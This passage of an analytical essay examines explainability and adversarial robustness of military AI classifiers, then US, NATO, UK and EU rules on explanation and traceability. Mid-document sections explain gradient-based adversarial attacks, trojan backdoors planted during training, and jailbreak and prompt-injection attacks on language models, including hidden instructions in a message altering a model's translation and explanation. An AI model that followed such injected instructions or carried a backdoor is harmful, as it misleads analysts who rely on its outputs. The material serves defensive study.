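A more radical reply is that explanations fail because they accompany a recommendation. When the software displays "missile launcher" and then explains that label, it gives the analyst only reasons to agree. In 2023 Tim Miller, whose work on contrastive questions appears above, proposed an approach he calls evaluative AI, in which the software makes no recommendation. The analyst considers several hypotheses, and the software shows the evidence for and against each.

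In the truck example, suppose 90% of launchers and 10% of fuel trucks show a long, rail-like shape from above. Seeing that shape multiplies the odds that the truck is a launcher rather than a fuel truck by 9 (0.90/0.10). Suppose also that 5% of launchers and 60% of fuel trucks have something resembling a hose reel at the back. Seeing that divides those odds by 12 (0.60/0.05). If the two kinds of truck are equally common, and the two features occur independently within each kind, the odds after seeing both features are 9 to 12, or a 43% chance of a launcher. The explanation "it has a launch rail" would have been true of the truck's appearance but left out the hose reel.

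Siu and colleagues drew a similar idea from their own results. Because people tend to approve whatever rule they see, the researchers suggest showing several rules and asking which one is valid, so that people can't simply answer "yes". They propose this for future research and did not test it.

Comparing hypotheses takes longer than accepting a label, and an analyst who already suspects a launcher may read only the evidence for one. The correct hypothesis may also be missing from the list, for example if the object is a decoy built to show a rail and no hose reel. To save time, designers might display the competing evidence only when the two highest scores are close. The truck's scores were 0.93 and 0.06, so under that rule the analyst would not have seen the evidence of the hose reel.

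## How adversarial vulnerability and opacity are linked

An adversarial example often fools only the classifier, because people do not notice the alteration, whereas a decoy with a false launch rail could also fool the analyst. Defence researchers have argued since at least 2017 that neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples is linked to their opacity. If they are right, work on explaining a model could also help to protect it.

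### A panda labelled a gibbon

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). An image classifier labelled a photograph "panda" with a score of 57.7%. After the researchers altered the photograph slightly, the classifier labelled it "gibbon" with a score of 99.3%. To a person, both pictures show the same panda. The example reached the Pentagon through *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a study by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government.

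The pattern that the researchers added looks like coloured noise, but it is not random. For each number in the picture, their software calculated whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error for the label "panda". It then moved every number by 0.007 in the direction that increased the error, which is about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. When given the pattern alone, the classifier labelled it "nematode", a kind of worm, with a score of only 8.2%.

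The method used to make the pattern only pushes a picture away from its correct label, and this picture of a panda happened to be classified as a gibbon. JASON is therefore wrong to describe the pattern as the most direct route from the panda to the gibbons.

A gradient-based attack uses almost the same calculation as a gradient saliency map. Engineers use the gradients to decide which pixels to highlight, and an attacker can use them to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. A method that reveals what a model is sensitive to can therefore help attackers as well as engineers.

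### JASON's argument from high dimensions

A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, so every such photograph is a point in a space of three million dimensions. Most points in that space are pure noise. Photographs of animals occupy tiny regions whose shapes JASON considers "almost unknowably intricate", and a network has to approximate these shapes with millions of weights.

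JASON concluded from this that nobody can tell from the weights exactly how a network does its task, or know how it will respond to every input, and that in so large a space "there will always be pockets which are misclassified". The gibbon is one example. JASON thought such mistakes might be tolerable in some commercial systems but probably not in military ones. It suggested building networks into larger systems whose other parts supervise them, and recommended that the Pentagon support the development of AI engineering as a discipline.

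The argument involves two kinds of dimension. A model's opacity depends largely on how many weights it has and how they combine, whereas an attacker benefits from having many inputs to alter. Large image networks have many of both, but a network with ten inputs and a million weights would be opaque even though an attacker could change only ten numbers.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves a result close to JASON's claim about pockets. It studies an artificial task in which a classifier must distinguish points on two concentric spheres. If the classifier makes any appreciable number of errors, a typical point must lie close to one of them. When the classifier gets 1% of the points wrong on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 2.3/√d, which is 0.10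 in 500 dimensions and 0.0013 in three million.

Real photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so these distances do not apply to them directly. The proof also counts against half of JASON's argument, because its limit is the same for every model, including one that people understand completely. On this task, making a classifier easier to understand would not protect it unless the classifier also made fewer errors.

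### The thesis of "Why the Failure?"

The US–UK research alliance that studied explanation for coalition operations took up the question a year after JASON. Tomsett, Widdicombe and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Failure?*, argued that interpretability and adversarial attacks are "conceptually linked", so that insights into one can provide insights into the other. Their argument has three steps:

1. Adversarial examples show that the boundaries a model draws between classes differ from the ones its builders intended.
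2. Studying adversarial examples therefore reveals something about how the model works.
3. Understanding how the model works should help engineers to defend it.

Suppose an invisible pattern changes the truck's label from "missile launcher" to "fuel truck". The builders meant the classifier to tell the two apart by parts such as rails and hose reels. Those parts have not changed, so the classifier must also depend on something else, and the pattern is a clue to what that is. The pattern also answers a contrastive question, because it shows a small change that would have made the output "fuel truck". But viewed on its own it looks like coloured noise, which is less useful to the analyst than the same kind of answer might be to a rejected loan applicant, who could learn that she should pay off a debt.

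JASON claims that opacity and vulnerability have a common cause, and *Why the Failure?* claims that research on each problem is useful for the other. Neither claim implies the much stronger one, that solving one problem would solve the other, and each of the three needs different evidence. Two problems can share a cause but need different solutions, and a tool can be useful for both without solving either. A buyer who believes the stronger claim might accept explanations in place of security tests.

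### A readable model that is easy to attack

Goodfellow and colleagues, whose panda JASON borrowed, gave an explanation that differs from JASON's. They blamed networks for being too simple in one respect, namely that they behave too much like linear models, in which the score is a weighted sum of the inputs:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

If an attacker may change each input by at most ε, the best choice is to raise the inputs with positive weights and lower those with negative weights. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

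ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

With 10,000 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the shift is 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.1 = 10. If the model turns a score s into a probability with the usual two-class formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), a shift from −5 to 5 raises the probability from 0.7% to 99.3%.

Random changes do far less, because most of them cancel out. If every weight has size 0.1 and the attacker chooses each direction by tossing a coin, the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.1 × √10,000 = 0.1, a hundredth of the shift from deliberate changes. This is why a classifier can cope with dust and sensor noise and still fail under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on randomly altered digits, and it still misclassified 86–90% of deliberately altered ones.

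They also attacked a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The alteration was visible, shifting pixels by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits.

Anyone can inspect such a model's weights and calculate exactly how much each pixel contributes, so a model can be vulnerable without being opaque. Defenders of JASON could reply that a model with 10,000 weights is not really readable. By Lipton's standard they would have a point, since no person could work through all of them. With the same weights and ε but only ten inputs, a person could easily simulate the model, and the greatest possible shift would be 0.01. The number of inputs therefore contributes to both problems, as JASON argued, even though neither requires intricacy.

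Linearity is a doubtful explanation for the panda. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable to adversarial examples. This is consistent with the formula, because a model with 100 times as many inputs is no easier to attack if its weights are 100 times smaller. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly by calculating where a deep network stops behaving linearly. The network was highly nonlinear even near the original picture, and it was less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The linear model is still a sound counterexample to the idea that only opaque models are vulnerable, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

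### Many weak clues or one strong one

A second worked example links the two problems more closely. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) imagined data with one strong clue to the label and many weak ones. The strong clue is either +1 or −1 and is right 95% of the time. Each weak clue is mostly noise, but its average leans slightly towards the correct label.

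Suppose there are 10,000 independent weak clues, each with a lean of 0.03 towards the correct class and a standard deviation of 1. One clue alone is almost useless. The average of all of them has the same lean, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The average falls on the wrong side only if it is more than three standard deviations below its mean, so a classifier that uses it is right about 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every clue by 0.06 towards the wrong class, the lean becomes −0.03 and the same classifier is right about 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue stays at 95%, because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn that clue from +1 to −1.

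Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on such data, any classifier that is right at least 99% of the time on ordinary inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack. More training data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the data distribution.

In this example, the robust classifier is also easier to explain. If the strong clue is a launch rail and the weak ones are faint textures, "it has a launch rail" is a complete and faithful explanation of the robust classifier's decision. The same explanation would be false for the more accurate classifier, because a true one would have to mention 10,000 textures. Choosing the robust, more readable classifier here lowers accuracy by about five percentage points.

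Real networks seem to use weak clues too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposed that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in ordinary data but do not survive small alterations. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe an experiment that supports this. The experimenters altered pictures so that a network mislabelled them, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. To a person, the training set would consist of mistakes, such as dogs labelled "cat". The new network nevertheless learned to classify ordinary pictures correctly, so the alterations must have carried real information about cats.

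On this account, opacity and vulnerability share a cause more specific than high dimensions. A network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, including patterns people cannot see. An attacker can reverse these unseen patterns without anyone noticing, and an explanation in familiar terms will leave them out.

### Features that share neurons

Another proposed common cause is superposition, in which a layer of the network represents each feature with a combination of neurons instead of a single one. A layer may have to represent many more features than it has neurons, and superposition lets it do so. The combinations overlap, but this does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

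Superposition would explain why engineers find single units so hard to interpret, since each unit helps represent many unrelated things. It also gives an attacker a way to fool the network. Suppose the combination of units that represents "launch rail" overlaps slightly, by 0.05, with those for 100 unrelated features. Raising each of those features by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the network's reading for a rail, although there is no rail and each change is tiny.

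Gorton and Lewis tested this idea on small artificial networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. When they changed the data so that the networks used more superposition, attacks did more damage. When they trained the networks to resist attacks, superposition fell. They also examined ResNet18, a standard image network, using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a list of features. Attacked pictures activated up to 2.8 times as many features as ordinary ones. Versions trained to resist attacks were easier for the autoencoders to reconstruct, which suggests less overlap. But Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a full-sized network to test its effect on robustness.

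In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted individual attacks on networks trained on an artificial task. A network with as many units as classes gave each class its own direction, and all 1,000 attempts to attack it failed. With fewer units, the directions overlapped, and the best attacks found by software closely matched those the researchers had calculated from the overlaps.

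Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers on ten classes, with a narrow layer just before the output. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. With only two units in the narrow layer, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. With ten units, enough for one per class, it fell to 0.16. The two-unit classifier was right only 59% of the time, compared with 89% for the ten-unit one, so the mechanism was clearest in a network too inaccurate to deploy. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary.

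In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that training a network to resist attacks does not always reduce superposition, which counts against superposition being the main cause. They estimated how many features a layer effectively represents before and after this training. The number rose by up to 100% in networks that had to tell apart two classes and fell by up to 60% in those with ten. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. A network with spare capacity may therefore become more robust by adding features, which would not obviously make it easier to interpret.

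Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, links superposition to non-robust features. In his small networks, training against attacks removed exactly the 70 features he had designed to be non-robust and kept the 30 robust ones. He had made the robust features 30 times as strong, however, so this result is unsurprising. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that a formula showing how an attack could use overlaps between features does not establish that the overlaps cause the vulnerability. So far, superposition has been shown to cause both adversarial vulnerability and opacity in small networks, and it is a plausible contributor in large ones.

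### Robust training and readable gradients

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which software alters each training picture to make the network's error as large as possible within a set limit, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a digit classifier, its error rate under their attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also noticed that its weights had become more localised and easier to interpret.

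Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tried to make networks both harder to attack and easier to interpret. They added a penalty for steep gradients to the training objective to reduce how much a tiny change in the input could affect the output. The resulting networks resisted attacks designed for other networks, and their gradients were easier to interpret as reasons for the output. When attackers fooled these networks, people rated the mistakes as more reasonable, which suggests that the attackers had to make changes that were meaningful to people.

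Tsipras and colleagues reported a similar benefit from adversarial training. The gradient maps of ordinary networks look like noise, whereas those of their robust networks followed features that people consider important. Their explanation is that people ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network that learns to ignore them too responds to images a little more as people do.

But making a network more robust does not always make its gradients more readable. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) measured how closely gradients matched an independent estimate of what realistic pictures look like. The match improved as robustness increased to a moderate level, then got worse. Networks trained to be excessively robust also lost accuracy.

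This is good evidence that work on one problem can help with the other, but it mostly concerns how maps look, and a map can look convincing without being faithful. If a robust classifier does ignore invisible textures, a bright patch over the launch rail is more likely to show the true reason for its label. Engineers would still have to confirm that by altering the rail. None of these studies tested whether the clearer maps helped analysts reject wrong labels.

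### Can an explanation reveal an attack?

It is less certain that explanations help with defence than the reverse. Tomsett and colleagues illustrated the link between the two problems with published examples and their own experiments. An explanation might reveal an attack if, for example, the attack scattered the bright pixels of the truck's saliency map across the picture instead of leaving them on the rail. But an analyst who distrusted scattered maps would presumably also reject some genuine but unusual pictures. An attacker who knew about this check could look for an alteration that kept the bright pixels on the rail, since Ghorbani and colleagues had already shown that it is possible to change a map without changing the label.

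A different kind of alarm would respond to unfamiliar inputs. A Gaussian process is a model that predicts from an input's similarity to its training examples and becomes less certain as that similarity falls. In the simplest case, with one training example and a standard measure of similarity, the share of the pre-training uncertainty that remains at distance d from the example is 1 − e^(−d²). This is 1% at a distance of 0.1, 63% at 1 and 98% at 2. A network's scores, by contrast, tend to keep growing as an input moves away from the boundary between classes, even where there were no training examples, and softmax turns them into ever greater confidence.

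The Gaussian process's warning would be useful to the analyst, but it has two limits as a defence. The altered panda differs only very slightly from the original in each pixel, so a Gaussian process that compared pictures pixel by pixel would not flag it as unfamiliar. To catch the attack, it would need a measure of similarity that the attacker could not exploit, and finding one is much the same problem as building a robust classifier. The standard calculation's running time also grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so ten times as many photographs take about 1,000 times as long, although engineers can use faster approximations.

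### Robust classifiers that still disagree with people

The first step in the argument of *Why the Failure?*, that a model's boundaries differ from its builders' intentions, has held up well. It even holds for classifiers trained to resist attacks. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, examined four of these. Their table of accuracy also gives a fair idea of how robust good image classifiers are. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255:

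| Classifier | Weights (millions) | Right on ordinary photographs | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Even the best of the four lost about 17 percentage points to alterations that people would hardly see. The two largest networks were also the most robust, but a network with 200 million weights is no easier to follow than one with 45 million. Engineers can therefore make a model much harder to attack without making it any easier to understand.

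Reznik and colleagues then generated 1,008 pictures that two of the classifiers confidently labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "golden retriever". Sixty people chose between the same two labels. The classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

The figures near 50% are less bad than they sound, because the average for the four classifiers had to be 50%. The two classifiers behind each picture disagree by design, so exactly one of them matches any given person. One classifier could still have agreed with people far more often than the others, but none did. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, whereas two people agreed with each other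 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these 17 did not agree with people any more often.

Adversarial training only requires a classifier to give stable answers on images that are almost identical to real photographs. It does not determine how the classifier labels images that differ more. A robust truck classifier might ignore invisible noise and still label an oddly shaped fuel truck a launcher when every analyst would disagree. Its owner would need an explanation, or a test on oddly shaped trucks, to discover the error.

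### GARD and TrojAI

US research agencies ran separate security programmes rather than relying on explanations to make models secure. DARPA announced one, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), in 2019. Researchers had usually built each defence against a known attack, and a new attack then defeated it. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad classes of attack, and realistic ways to test those defences.

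GARD's most tangible results were tools for testing. Its teams produced Armory, a platform for running attacks and defences under the same conditions, and extended the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library that IBM had started. They also released a collection of photographs of printed patches designed to fool object detectors, since an enemy is more likely to paint a vehicle than to edit the analyst's image file. Military testers can use these tools to measure how a classifier performs under known attacks, but not to guarantee its performance under an attack that nobody has tried. GARD did not produce a general defence that provides the guarantee implied by its full name, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception.

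IARPA's TrojAI programme dealt with a different threat, the trojan or backdoor, which is a hidden response that someone plants in a model during training. A classifier with a trojan might label ordinary trucks correctly but call any truck with a certain mark a civilian bus. Accuracy tests will not reveal this unless the test pictures include the mark. TrojAI set out to develop software that could detect trojans in finished models, and the standards agency NIST ran public tests in which teams had to identify the tampered models in a mixed batch.

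The teams developed two main approaches. One looks for statistical traces of tampering in the weights, and the other searches for a small change that would push many different inputs towards the same label, as a trojan's trigger does. Both can work without anyone understanding the model. A detector can learn to recognise tampered weights from thousands of examples, but its verdict comes with no more explanation than the truck classifier's label. In that sense TrojAI made progress on security without making models less opaque. It remains difficult to detect unfamiliar kinds of trojan, inspect very large language models, or remove a trojan without damaging the model, and a test that finds no trojan does not prove that the model has none.

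### Language models

Attacks on language models rarely need invisible changes. An attacker can write text that causes a model to violate its safety rules (a jailbreak) or hide instructions in a document the model will process (prompt injection). Language models also have an enormous number of possible inputs, with no agreed equivalent of "4 steps out of 255" to limit what a defender must withstand.

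In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against such attacks. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The tests are over a year old and are weak evidence about any particular model now in service. However, the same thing happened with image classifiers, where defences often failed once someone designed an attack for them.

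When an analyst relies on a model to translate a message, the person who wrote the message controls part of the model's input. The model generates both the translation and its explanation of the translation from that input. If instructions hidden in the message can change the translation, they may also change the explanation. The analyst would be safer asking a separate translator, human or machine, than asking the same model why it chose those words.

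## What military policy and civil law require

Before buying the truck classifier, an army must check whether it meets official rules as well as how it performs in tests. These rules use words such as "traceable", "understandable" and "transparent", but most do not specify who must understand the system, what they must understand, when, or what would count as proof. Civil rules tend to be more specific, partly because courts have had to settle disputes over them.

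### Reconstructing a strike and checking a label beforehand

Traceability lets investigators reconstruct from records how engineers built a system and how it reached an output. An explanation at the time of decision gives an analyst information she can use before a commander issues an order. Official texts often put the two under one heading, although a system can provide either without the other.

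Suppose the classifier relies on the desert background, as in the engineers' test described earlier. The army's software stores each photograph with the time, the sensor's angle, the three scores, the model version and a copy of the analyst's screen, which shows only "missile launcher, 0.93". The commander orders the strike, and the truck turns out to have carried fuel. Investigators load the stored model and get the same 0.93 score. When they replace the desert behind the truck with grass, the label changes to "fuel truck". The system is fully traceable, but the analyst had no explanation of the label when she needed one.

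Another army's software runs the grass test automatically and shows the analyst that the label depends on the background. She warns the commander, who orders the strike anyway. The software keeps no records, and the supplier replaces the model that night. The analyst had a good explanation, but a tribunal cannot check what her screen showed or repeat the test.

Keeping such records for a classifier takes little storage. A network with 25 million four-byte weights occupies 100 megabytes, so saving a new version every week adds about 5 gigabytes a year. Saving ten thousand three-megabyte photographs a day adds about 11 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive.

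Language models are harder to preserve. A supplier may run the model on its own servers and withdraw a version without handing over the weights. The model also usually picks each word partly at random, so it can translate the same intercepted message differently the next day. An army can store the message and the translation, but it can't test why the model produced that translation unless its contract also guarantees continued access to that version of the model.

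### The main military wordings

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that systems should be "traceable". Its *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets more detailed rules for weapons. NATO adopted a principle of "explainability and traceability" in 2021 and kept it when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024. The UK Ministry of Defence included "understanding" among the five principles in its policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022).

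| Text | Who must understand | What they must understand | When | How an army could show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "traceable" principle | "Relevant personnel" | The technology, its development and its operation | Not specified | Auditable methods, data sources and documents |
| Directive 3000.09 | Trained operators and "relevant personnel" | For operators, the controls and the system's status; for others, its technology and data sources | During use, for operators | Testing, and review by senior officials for many autonomous weapons |
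| NATO principle | Nobody named | AI applications | Not specified | Review and validation by NATO or a member state |
| UK "understanding" principle | "Relevant individuals" | Systems and their outputs | Not specified, but designers must provide for it | Audit of the system or its outputs |

Of these four texts, only the British one mentions outputs. The American and NATO wordings concern the technology or the application as a whole, so an army could argue that a training course and design documents satisfy them. An analyst who has taken the course may know that the classifier often fails on unfamiliar backgrounds, but she won't necessarily know whether it relied on the background for a particular output.

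The British policy paper also acknowledges that some machine learning systems are difficult to explain fully. It requires that people can audit those systems or their outputs, to a level that satisfies whoever is formally accountable. Auditing outputs could mean comparing 1,000 of a system's vehicle labels with what soldiers later identified on the ground. That would measure accuracy without explaining any label, so a system could meet the principle by being well tested.

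All four texts depend on words such as "appropriate" or "relevant". A general rule needs some flexibility, since a mechanic and a mission commander require different information. But the texts leave someone else to decide whether the analyst is a "relevant" person and how much understanding is "appropriate" for her. Unless a contract settles both points, the supplier can settle them in its own favour.

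The ministry turned its principles into procedures in *JSP 936*, a directive on dependable AI whose first part appeared in November 2024. Project teams must manage the risks of AI throughout a system's life, and defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for its ethical use. An auditor can therefore question a responsible officer and read the project's records. The directive doesn't set a pass mark for an analyst's understanding, such as the share of background errors she must catch in a trial.

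### Which systems the American directive covers

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires controls that are "readily understandable to trained operators", and technologies and data sources that are "explainable by relevant personnel". The last phrase refers to people who can explain the technology, perhaps to a reviewer. It does not clearly require the system to explain an output to the analyst.

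The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover the truck classifier. A classifier inside a missile is part of a weapon, but one on an analyst's workstation that labels pictures from an unarmed drone may not be, even if a strike follows within minutes. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends the more modest step of tightening the definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

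Where the directive does apply, the people who use the weapon must also take appropriate care and obey the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). These duties are hard to meet if the screen gives no warning that a label is doubtful.

Outsiders can see little of how the Pentagon checks compliance. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before units receive them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Congress has somewhat better access. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons among the notable provisions of the defence act for fiscal 2026. The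 Emerging Technology Observatory's summary of a waiver provision describes a duty to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, with the reasons and expected duration. Part of the notice may be classified. The notice would show when the Pentagon had waived the directive's review, but not whether an analyst could understand a weapon that had passed it.

### What changed in Washington in 2026

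On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda. One is the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes the three as an agenda for adopting AI at "wartime speed". The Pentagon also adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A supplier who thinks a language model's written reasons are too unreliable for targeting can therefore warn the Pentagon but cannot forbid that use in the contract.

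President Trump followed this on 5 June with a memorandum to the national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each word:

- Reliability is performing as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions.
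- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct them as needed.

The words "traceable", "explainable" and "transparent" do not appear in the memorandum. A classifier could have all four properties without giving the analyst a reason for any label. The robustness requirement may still protect the driver of the fuel truck better than a vague duty to explain would, because it rules out a classifier that fails whenever the background changes. But the memorandum sets no limit on how much performance a system may lose outside its intended conditions, so the protection depends on the test standards officials write.

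The memorandum also cancelled the Biden administration's main memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance issued under it, and it required agencies to bring their other policies into line. It doesn't mention the 2020 ethical principles. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with those principles, so how far they bind weapons depends partly on what replaces that directive.

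Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive. Nearly two weeks after that deadline, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still described the 2023 directive as the rule. The memorandum also orders annual reviews, which, as CSIS points out, put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. If a contract requires only compliance with the directive, its requirements may therefore change from year to year, so an army that wants its analysts to see the grass test should write that test into the contract.

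NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The 2023 text is less strict. It allows autonomous weapons, subject to conditions, and defines them as weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The official added that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use. That determines whom a tribunal would question, but it doesn't entitle the operator to any particular information.

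The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act, finished on 10 June, is more concrete. It would require weapons covered by the new rules to give controllers "adequate monitoring data" and to keep "records of target selection data and logic", as the Arms Control Association summarises it. The draft thus separates the duty to inform controllers when they decide from the duty to keep records for reconstructing the decision later. It would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft has no legal force until both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

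The draft's most important word for explanation is "logic", which is as ambiguous as "explainable". An army could store the weights and claim to have recorded the logic, because the summary doesn't specify who must be able to understand it. The draft would also make the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for checking that systems work as expected against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

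### European guidance, the United Nations and the law of war

In May 2025 the European Defence Agency, which helps EU defence ministries cooperate, published the white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*. It brings together concepts, standards and recommendations, including some on explainability and human oversight. A ministry can copy its definitions into a contract, but the white paper itself is not legally binding.

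Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but no treaty on these weapons yet determines what an analyst must see. They gave a group of experts until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to draft, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument. Governments would still have to negotiate and ratify a treaty after that. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the talks lack even an agreed definition of autonomous weapons.

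Armies must follow the existing law of war. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, although it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The rule requires the commander to check the truck, and she can do that without knowing anything about the classifier, for instance by sending a second drone to look for the hose reel. But if she relies on the classifier alone and an easy check would have shown that the label depended on sand, a court could reasonably ask why nobody made that check.

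### A refused phone contract and the right to know why

The clearest legal account of an explanation comes from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in February 2025. The dispute began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing ten euros a month. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not be relied on to pay, and she asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria how it had reached that result.

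The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to obtain the result. The organisation using the data must give the explanation in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation meets this requirement.

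The word "actually" rules out a plausible but unfaithful account, and requiring the explanation to be intelligible rules out a list of weights. None of the military texts combines these two requirements so clearly. If an army took "records of target selection data and logic" to mean a file of weights, it would be using a meaning of "logic" that this court has rejected for people seeking an explanation.

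The court also suggested that a company may be able to meet its duty to explain by telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result. In an invented example, a lender requires 560 points, an applicant has 540, and each missed payment lowers her score by 30. The lender can tell her that with one fewer missed payment she would have scored 570 and passed. This answers the contrastive question "why did you refuse me rather than accept me?", and she can check whether she missed that payment.

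The court did not let companies refuse an explanation solely by objecting that it would reveal trade secrets. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' rights and decides how much the person may see. Armies could do the same with military secrets by letting a cleared examiner inspect what the truck's crew must not learn. The authority or court can also test an explanation, which matters because two correct SHAP calculations can rank the same features differently.

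The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. It can apply even when a human takes the final step, because the same court had held in December 2023, in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding. A bank clerk who almost always follows the score does not make the decision a human one. By analogy, a commander who almost always accepts "missile launcher, 0.93" could be said to have left the decision to the classifier. The analogy has no legal force, since the GDPR does not cover activities outside EU law, such as those that protect national security.

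### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides its requirements among several people. It applies the strictest ones to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit, policing and border control:

- The organisation that uses the system must receive one "sufficiently transparent" for it to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that cover accuracy and known risks.
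- The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, watch for automation bias, override it and stop it.
- Authorities can examine technical documents and automatic logs, which organisations must generally keep for at least six months.
- A person whom a decision seriously affects can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in it and of the main elements of the decision.

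The logs provide traceability, while the duties towards overseers apply when a decision is made, so the law separates the two requirements that the NATO principle combines in one phrase. Providers must also show that a system complies before they sell it, in many cases through their own assessment and in some through an outside body. A company that breaks the main rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

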